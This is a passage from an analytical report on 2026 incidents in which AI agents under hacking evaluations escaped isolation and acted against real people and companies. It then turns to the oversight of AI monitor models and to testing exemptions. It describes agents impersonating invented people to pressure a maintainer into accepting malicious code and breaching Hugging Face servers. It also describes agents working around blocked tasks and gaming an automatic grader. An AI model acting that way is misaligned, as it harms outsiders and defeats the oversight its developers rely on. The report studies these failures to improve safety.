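Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's records system. It builds a copy of such a system and asks the model to get in. If the model's filters are on, the model refuses, and the laboratory learns only that the filters work on that request. Before deciding how strong the filters should be, or whether to release the model at all, the laboratory also needs to know what a criminal could do after finding a wording that gets past the filters, or after stealing the model and removing them.

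OpenAI runs its hacking tests without the filters that screen its products for dangerous cyber activity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, did the same and also connected its agents to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that a capable human attacker would have internet access and that the agents needed to download tools. A model that cannot look up a manual during a test may seem much less dangerous than it would be in a criminal's hands.

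AISI calls testing with safeguards switched off common practice, and Anthropic describes running without cyber safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. No statute created this exemption. Nobody would sell a product in this condition, but testers accept it because the purpose is protective and they expect the model's actions to stay inside the test.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

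While comparing two practice networks in late July 2026, AISI had seven models try to solve a security challenge on them, 122 times in all. It turned off the filters, allowed internet access, and did not specifically instruct the agents to leave real people alone. Until then, it had not been clear to AISI that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and posed online as several invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them to run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure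 environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert and not because a technical barrier prevented it.

The unwanted actions began on 25 July. AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and they have added monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. They also check that each task has a solution. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute resumed most of its testing around 1 October, two months after the incident.

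### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI turned off its cyber filters and ran the agents without the instructions and action reviews that help keep its commercial agents within bounds. It tried to isolate the agents, but they used a shared internal service for installing software to reach the internet and one another. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

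Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read the very long transcripts, and they did not examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's planned repairs.

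The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and keys, and copied four private collections of source code. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to its own customers. The agents also misused an account at a company OpenAI does not name and a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing service.

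Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of the shared software service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

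OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI has since shut down the research model, removed the shared service from its test environment and blocked risky tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly. It is also expanding its monitoring of agents' reasoning. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

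### Claude's actions on real websites

The actions Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were less dramatic, and not all of them happened in tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

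The cases Anthropic describes in detail came from ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). In most of them, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The main weaknesses were live internet access and unclear instructions about which sites and actions were off limits.

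Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check its judgement that the impact was minimal.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Access will stay off until the company confirms that its security and monitoring measures are in place.

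### Separating the causes

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether each incident would still have happened if the tester had changed only one thing. These are estimates:

| Change | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cyber filters on | Would probably have prevented it, but also ruined the test | Same as AISI | Little effect on most cases |
| Tell agents what is off limits and review risky actions | Might have prevented it | Would probably have prevented most of it | Might have prevented some cases |
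| Isolate the agents properly | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented the cases in tests |
| Monitor the agents live | Could have stopped it within minutes | Could have stopped it, if staff had acted on the alerts | Might have stopped some of the actions |

The second row matters most for judging the exemption, because testers often treat "safeguards" as one thing. A filter that blocks attack code defeats the purpose of a hacking test, but an agent told to leave other people's computers alone can still attack the practice target at full strength.

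After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its commercial products, and the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its action reviewer, a second model that checks risky steps before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI already knew what kind of attack to look for. The extra instructions might also lower a model's score by making it more cautious in general, but a tester can measure that effect by running some tasks with and without them.

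AISI's isolation barrier protected the institute's own systems as designed, and no agent tried to break through it, but nothing equivalent protected people on the internet. OpenAI intended to protect outsiders but failed. Anthropic had a similar failure in four earlier cyber tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in the three cases Anthropic had found by July.

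Slow decisions at OpenAI did as much damage as poor detection. Its tools raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, and staff correctly traced it to the test. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but that alert would have helped only if someone had been willing to stop the test. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours, which left little time to act.

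The models' own conduct was also a cause. All seven models in AISI's test worked under the same permissive conditions, but Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought the people it targeted were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by recreating the evaluation with simulated people in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

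Badly designed tasks made such conduct more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. These make up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going out of bounds. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs with correct instructions, so better tasks alone would not have prevented it.

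Testers cannot easily correct a model's behavior before testing it, because one purpose of the test is to find bad behavior. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Whether to cut tests off from the internet

Cutting off internet access is the simplest remedy and a sensible first step for a laboratory that has just discovered a problem. But under a permanent ban, agents could not download new hacking tools during tests, so a company might underestimate what its model can do and release it with filters that are too weak.

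Restrictions can also change how a model behaves. If a practice network looks artificial, a model may recognise the test and act more carefully than it would elsewhere. AISI and Anthropic found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). These explanations are harder to tell apart when the test is less realistic.

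The case for live access is even stronger for everyday tasks, because customers will send Claude to real websites however Anthropic tests it. If Anthropic never tests this itself, customers and the websites' owners will be the first to discover how the model behaves there. According to PyTorchKR's summary, Anthropic expects clearer instructions to prevent some failures, but customers give models ambiguous tasks every day.

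For hacking tests, though, the loss of realism may be smaller than it seems. Järviniemi and colleagues reproduced Mythos 5's attacks without involving any real maintainers, so a good simulation could have revealed the problem. An open connection can also make a test less informative. Many of OpenAI's agents worked out the hidden codes without carrying out the intended attack, and the scoring system would have accepted those codes. A high score would then have shown that the agents could cheat, which is useful to know but not what OpenAI wanted to measure.

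A badly planned restriction can provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings more often when tools or internet access were missing or broken. In May, for example, an agent that could not open the online documents it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to break into the software service to get them. A tester who removes internet access should therefore supply copies of whatever the task requires, and not penalise the agent for reporting that a task is impossible.

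Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, but AISI can still allow it for a good reason. This policy seems better than either a ban or the old default. A test of whether an agent can book a train ticket might justify access to one railway's website, but a test of attack skills rarely needs the whole internet. Live monitoring is useful in both cases. In August Anthropic announced a system that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a system will sometimes stop a harmless run, but repeating a run is much easier than replacing a disconnected computer in a hospital.

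### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. The suit relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

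OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, so the state's claims remain allegations.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May, June and early July support this, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led it to respond sooner. In OpenAI's defence, the agents used previously unknown flaws, and the managers who handled the July compromise did not realise that agents were coordinating. But they knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and the company restarted its cyber tests two days later.

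The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count differently, such as by the number of customers misled. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably have the greatest effect. The public nuisance claim may be hard to prove, because the state has to show interference with rights that a whole community shares, and most of the damage fell on one company.

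### Whether testing exemptions cover harm to outsiders

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before an AI system or model goes on the market or into service. Such work must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Colorado's 2024 act, which never took effect, had a very similar exemption.

The EU defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI meant ExploitGym to stay inside a simulation, so if EU law applied, the test of its unreleased research model would probably be exempt even after the agents had broken out and reached real companies. As with cybersecurity software, the classification depends more on the developer's purpose than on the consequences. People who take part in real-world tests of high-risk systems generally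 have to give informed consent, but Hugging Face's customers had no chance to do so.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not exempt testing as a whole. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models used only internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most kinds of incident the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also lists cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. That exception is reasonable when researchers provoke deception on purpose, but it should not apply to ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. However, the deception must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that its agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic grader.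 It is therefore uncertain whether the law required OpenAI to report a break-in at another company.

None of these provisions exempts testers from other laws. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, and data protection rules still apply. Criminal hacking laws are less useful because they usually require a person who intended the access, and nobody at OpenAI or AISI intended it. A negligence claim would do little for the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive, who lost some time and perhaps some trust in strangers but no money, so a court could not easily award damages.

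The exemptions therefore leave outsiders with some remedies after a test goes wrong, but few rules to make tests safer beforehand. Governments have begun to publish advice, such as Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all contacted outsiders whom their agents had affected, but neither the EU's testing exemption nor SB 53 requires testers to do this.

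## Security and monitoring models inside AI companies

After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to monitor their AI agents more closely, and they use other AI models for some of this monitoring. These monitor models can read customers' conversations, employees' work and the records of other agents, and some can stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's safety policy does not exempt them from review. But under the policy, whether a model is reviewed depends mostly on how risky it is, so Anthropic could use a model it has already assessed as a powerful monitor without assessing it again. California and the EU also regulate some internal use of AI, mainly where it could contribute to a catastrophe.

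### What the models read and what they can block

Monitoring is a standard safeguard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists it as one of five current practices, along with others such as filtering training data and controlling who gets access.

The best-documented monitors detect customers who misuse a product. In October 2024, Anthropic outlined a system in which a small, cheap Claude model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger Claude model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each reply, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should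 review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1 per cent. If Claude had 10 million harmless conversations a day, that rate would produce 100,000 false alarms a day. Staff could not read them all, so the model's priority scores would largely determine whose conversations they read.

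Other monitors watch agents at work inside the company. In an appendix on these monitors, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring after the event from "blocking interventions", which include isolated environments, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can stop an agent's action. OpenAI's action reviewer works similarly. Monitors that only read can miss sabotage or expose private material, and those that can block actions may also stop an engineer from making an urgent repair.

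Anthropic plans to go much further. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it aims for an "eyes on everything" state in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to analyse the logs. The AI would look for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the published principles for Claude. Few employees would have such a wide view of the company's work.

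Companies may still have too few internal safeguards. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). This is a good reason not to make monitors slow and expensive to introduce. An agent with no monitor is probably more dangerous than one with a poorly reviewed monitor, as long as the monitor cannot do harm itself.

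### When Anthropic must assess an internal model

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December, according to Anthropic. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model the company has released to the public.

The report must cover a model that Anthropic uses only internally if the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. The relevant risks are automated AI research and "high-stakes misalignment", where an AI system that people rely on heavily pursues goals they did not intend. At a minimum, the report must cover internal models that carry out large-scale research on their own. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks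 than those the company has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

The policy's rules on scope, approval and review contain no exemption for monitors or security agents. Its description of high-stakes misalignment refers to systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and some ability to act alone and conceal what they do, which fits a powerful monitor fairly well. If Anthropic used a new, stronger model only to guard its network, that model might well qualify.

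The policy is less clear about new uses of an existing model. Suppose Anthropic has released a model and analysed its risks, and then lets it reject code changes and lock employees' accounts. The model is no more capable than before, so nothing in the policy clearly requires a new analysis. The next Risk Report would cover the model and should describe important changes in safeguards, but it might not appear for months. This gap is not an exemption for security work, since it would also exist if Anthropic put the model in charge of paying suppliers.

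Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide what to do about the models it covers. They must then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that doing so adds little to the risk competitors already create. Some checks come earlier, since the August report also has a section on reviews before internal deployment. But the policy does not require separate approval for using a model as a monitor.

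An outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request one. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and it is uncertain whether any model has. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has met the threshold as a company but that no existing model triggers the review.

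OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also extended their frameworks to some internal use. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered significant agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced the frontier of capability. An internal group recommended safeguards, and the company's leaders made the final decision. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. Both versions are more than a year old, so they do not establish what either company now requires of a monitor.

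### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 applies to internal use and has no exemption for monitors. The catastrophic-risk framework that each large developer publishes must address the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Each developer must follow its framework but also writes it, so California leaves most decisions about a particular monitor to the company.

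The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A monitor's failure to notice an agent preparing a huge cyberattack might qualify, but a monitor exposing employees' private messages would not. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and many classifiers are trained with far fewer.

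New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. New York largely modelled the final law on California's, so the act probably treats internal use in much the same way.

In the EU, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to manage the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Under an exemption in Recital 97 of the Act, a developer's duties should not apply to a model it uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with "systemic risk", the most powerful class, should always be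 subject to the relevant duties.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before release. It is debatable whether this exclusion covers an unreleased model that guards a live network. Guarding a network is not research, but the company might also be testing the model.

These rules treat three plausible monitors quite differently:

| Monitor | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
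|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model, never released, that guards the company's network | Needs assessment if Anthropic finds significantly greater risks | Within the framework, for catastrophic risks | Unclear until release |
| Released frontier model that gains the power to block code changes | In the next Risk Report, with no clear duty to act sooner | Within the framework, for catastrophic risks | Duties already apply to the model |
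| Small classifier that scans customers' conversations | Described as a safeguard, not assessed as a source of risk | Outside, because it is too small | Probably outside, because it has one narrow use |

The small classifier comes closest to an exemption based on its protective role. A Risk Report must discuss how well Anthropic's safeguards work, so it may cover the classifier's missed detections. But there is little reason for a policy about catastrophic risk to address the harm the classifier could do by exposing conversations or flagging innocent customers.

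Writing for the Brennan Center, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. California has already accepted that principle for catastrophic harms. For smaller harms, people have to rely on general privacy and employment laws.

### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experiment that treats safety work differently from work on more capable AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

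Under this wording, safety and security work can begin at once, not because the commitment expressly permits it but because the commitment restricts only research with a different aim. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the experiment as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A model that searches a network for intruders is not building a successor, so its work falls outside the purpose of the wait. Amodei also argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

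If Anthropic also delayed the safety work, it would discover weaknesses in its safeguards two weeks later and would have to monitor its most advanced agents with an older model in the meantime.

But the boundary between safety and capabilities is hard to draw. Suppose the new model checks code that other agents have written for the next training run, to catch sabotage. If it also finds ordinary bugs and cuts approval time from a day to minutes, it speeds up the research. Or suppose a better monitor lets Anthropic safely run 10,000 research agents instead of 1,000. Neither use is "aimed at" improving future models, although both would probably do so. As with the EU's exclusion for cybersecurity software, the classification depends on the system's purpose as described by the company that benefits.

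The first two weeks are also when Anthropic has the least experience with a model. It would be odd to keep a new model away from research during that time while giving it control over employees' accounts. The 14-day rule does not prevent this, but other checks might. Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A new model could also start security work by reading logs and writing reports, and gain the power to block activity later.

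Critics have mostly objected that the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei would like legislation to impose a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Häggström calculates that 14 days for each of six more generations of models would add up to only 84 days, and thinks Anthropic should stop instead. That figure assumes no progress during each wait, so the delay will be shorter if monitors and code reviewers speed up research in the meantime.

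Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes a stricter rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Outsiders could then see what the companies' researchers were working with, but classification would still be difficult, because someone would have to decide whether a monitor that reviews code was part of research and development.

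### Monitors with the same blind spots

A company often builds its monitors from the same family of models as the agents they watch. These models may be trained on similar data with similar methods. If training leads an agent to treat a dangerous action as harmless, the monitor may make the same mistake and approve the action.

Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions and each of two monitors misses 10 per cent of them. If the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, only about 10 actions get past both. If their mistakes are identical, 100 get past both, and the second monitor makes the company more confident without catching anything extra. With two related models as monitors, the number would probably fall between 10 and 100, but a company cannot work it out from each monitor's separate score.

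Claude's self-assessment is an extreme case, because the model that answered the customer also judges the answer. The 78 per cent figure measures agreement with another AI classifier, so harm that both overlook does not count as a miss, and the figure does not settle how serious the problem is. A customer who has convinced Claude that a request is innocent may also have influenced its assessment, since Claude is judging the same conversation.

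However, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so its blind spots must differ from theirs to some extent. Anthropic uses it as an additional layer of monitoring and has used its results to improve other classifiers. Because the same model does both the work and the assessing, the monitor becomes more capable whenever the product does.

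Using a monitor from a different developer would reduce shared mistakes, but a weaker model might not understand what a stronger agent was doing. Anthropic would also have to show its unreleased research to a model from OpenAI or Google, unless it ran a downloadable model on its own computers. Another option is a simple fixed rule, such as one that forbids agents to copy a model's weights outside the company. Such a rule does not require anyone to judge whether a particular copy looks suspicious, but it covers only dangers that someone has thought of.

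In the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it "likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. It considers prevention only "somewhat likely" for severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive, though it thinks such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Pervasive misalignment is the more worrying case for shared blind spots because it could affect both a monitor and an agent if they came from the same model.

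The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review takes little effort and may catch errors that tired human readers miss. But it is weak evidence that the assessment is right about Claude, because a model with a hidden fault might overlook the same fault in the report. Anthropic accepts a version of this concern in its recommendations for the whole industry. It wants companies to consider carefully, once AI does much of the work behind a risk assessment, whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

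### Who controls the monitor

A person who controls a company-wide monitor can learn a great deal about customers, colleagues and unreleased research, and may also be able to hide things. For example, a manager who wants to finish a training run before a deadline could add the run's agents to a list of trusted ones. The alerts would stop, and anyone reading the monitor's records would seem to see an improvement in the agents' behavior. Unlike CrowdStrike's faulty update, this change would not crash anything, so people outside the monitoring team might never notice it.

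An intruder would have similar reasons to want control of a monitor. The attackers who took over Trivy obtained passwords to other systems. A monitor's logs might also contain passwords, and they might reveal what the company's security staff look for.

Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers across the industry be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive, and it would mean accounting for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the company's products. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own. According to its history of the policy, in May 2025 it had expressly excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand.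 This exclusion applied to a type of attacker rather than a type of protective system.

Anthropic does commit to some internal checks. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, so many people could notice if it described a monitor that did not exist or had stopped working. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. The planned monitoring of insiders could weaken these protections, because an AI system that searches the company's logs for unusual behaviour might flag that an engineer had opened many safety records the day before an anonymous complaint arrived. Anthropic could reduce this risk by keeping its complaint system outside the monitor's reach and requiring more than one team to approve changes to what the monitor looks for.

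### Whether outside evaluators can inspect these systems

Employees still depend on the company for their jobs, so outsiders are better placed to check whether its monitors work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. METR had previously investigated OpenAI's test incident. Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. By late November, CyberScoop also listed SecureBio and Accenture among the embedded evaluators.

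Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and follow several measurements, including how well people can oversee and interrupt the company's agents. Evaluators could hardly check that measurement without examining the monitors, so their work probably extends to them. But the plan would let evaluators inspect monitors without giving them the power to approve them. If METR published a finding that a monitor misses half of the planted attacks in a trial, Anthropic could keep using that monitor.

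In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Whether anyone inspects a particular monitor therefore depends on those agreements. OpenAI has reason to include its monitors, since its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports independent assessments and cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger monitoring and incident response.

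According to GovAI's summary, the case for embedding evaluators in a company is that some risks depend on its internal systems and practices. Monitors are a clear example, because an outsider with access only to the finished model cannot find out how many alerts staff ignored last month or who can turn an alert off. Someone inside can check the records and ask the engineer on duty. However, evaluators who spend months in an office may come to see its habits as normal, and they need the company's cooperation to stay.

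Legislation could require such inspections. In passages that Lifland quotes and supports, Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks each time they deploy a new frontier model internally. Embedded evaluators would check that safety controls, which would naturally include monitors, are adequate and "operate as described". Assessing each new model would still miss an old model with new powers, unless the evaluators noticed the change. A separate proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have independent evaluators review companies' risk reports and would require security against threats from inside and outside a company.

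The audits planned under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, could cover more companies. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before the standards are set. If the standards cover only controls on AI products and research agents, an auditor could confirm that a company has a monitor without testing what the monitor misses or who can switch it off.

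## What the cases share, and what oversight would fit

In most of the eight cases, someone gave a protective system wide access or the power to act alone, and then checked it less than the danger justified. The cases differ widely in how this happened and in whether more scrutiny would have helped.

| Case | Form of exemption | Reason for it | Access or power | What failed | Did the exemption contribute? |
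|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and cybersecurity software | Definition in a recital | None stated | Can disconnect machines that run infrastructure | Nothing yet | No, the duties start in December 2027 |
| Fraud detection in Colorado and Michigan | Law in Colorado, trust in software in Michigan | Supporters cite secrecy | Can stop payments and accuse people | Mass false accusations in Michigan | Very probably in Michigan; Colorado's law is not yet in force |
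| Defensive weapons | Lighter procedure | None stated, probably speed | Can fire without an order | Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft | No, the rule came later, but a senior review might have helped |
| CrowdStrike | Lighter procedure | Speed | Runs in the Windows kernel | 8.5 million computers crashed | Yes, for nearly all the crashes |
| Trivy and Orion | Habit and vendor advice | Prompt updates, fewer false alarms | Keys and powerful accounts | Attackers hijacked updates | Partly for Trivy, little for Orion |
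| Trusted access programmes | Fewer filters for vetted users | Filters block defenders | Models that can write exploits | Unknown, since the companies publish no misuse figures | Unknown |
| Safety tests | Common practice, plus legal exemptions for research | Testers need to see the worst case | Hacking skill and internet access | Agents attacked outsiders | Partly, but poor isolation mattered more |
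| Monitor models | No explicit exemption, but a gap for new uses of old models | None | Can read conversations and block work | No known accident | Not applicable |

### Where the cases differ

All the documented harm followed from habits or from an organisation's own procedures. The exemptions for security software in the EU and fraud detection in Colorado belong to rules that do not apply yet, and the Pentagon wrote its directive nine years after the Patriot shootdowns. Repealing all three exemptions would not have prevented any of these accidents. The exemptions are too new for this to show that they are harmless, but a regulator who looks only for clauses to repeal will miss much of the problem.

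The missing scrutiny mattered most at CrowdStrike and in Michigan. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, and Michigan had once left fraud accusations to employees, so both skipped a check they knew how to carry out. The missing scrutiny mattered least for Orion, since the same intruders also got into networks by other routes. Trivy is somewhere in between, because better isolation would have protected its users' keys, but those users needed the same isolation for every other outside program in their build systems.

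The failing system was an AI agent only in the safety tests. MiDAS applied fixed rules, engineers wrote CrowdStrike's faulty update, and Trivy looks up flaws in a list. The older cases show what can go wrong with such access, but not how often an AI model misjudges an attack.

The cases can't show how often protective systems fail either. People investigated CrowdStrike's update because it crashed computers, but they don't write root cause analyses of updates that work. None of the cases includes proven misuse by an operator, such as a manager searching a protective system's records to find a whistleblower. Such misuse may be rare, or it may leave little trace when the person responsible controls the records.

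### The argument for stricter oversight

The case for giving protective systems more scrutiny than other software has five premises:

1. Protective systems have unusual access or power.
2. They fail, or attackers take them over, often enough to matter.
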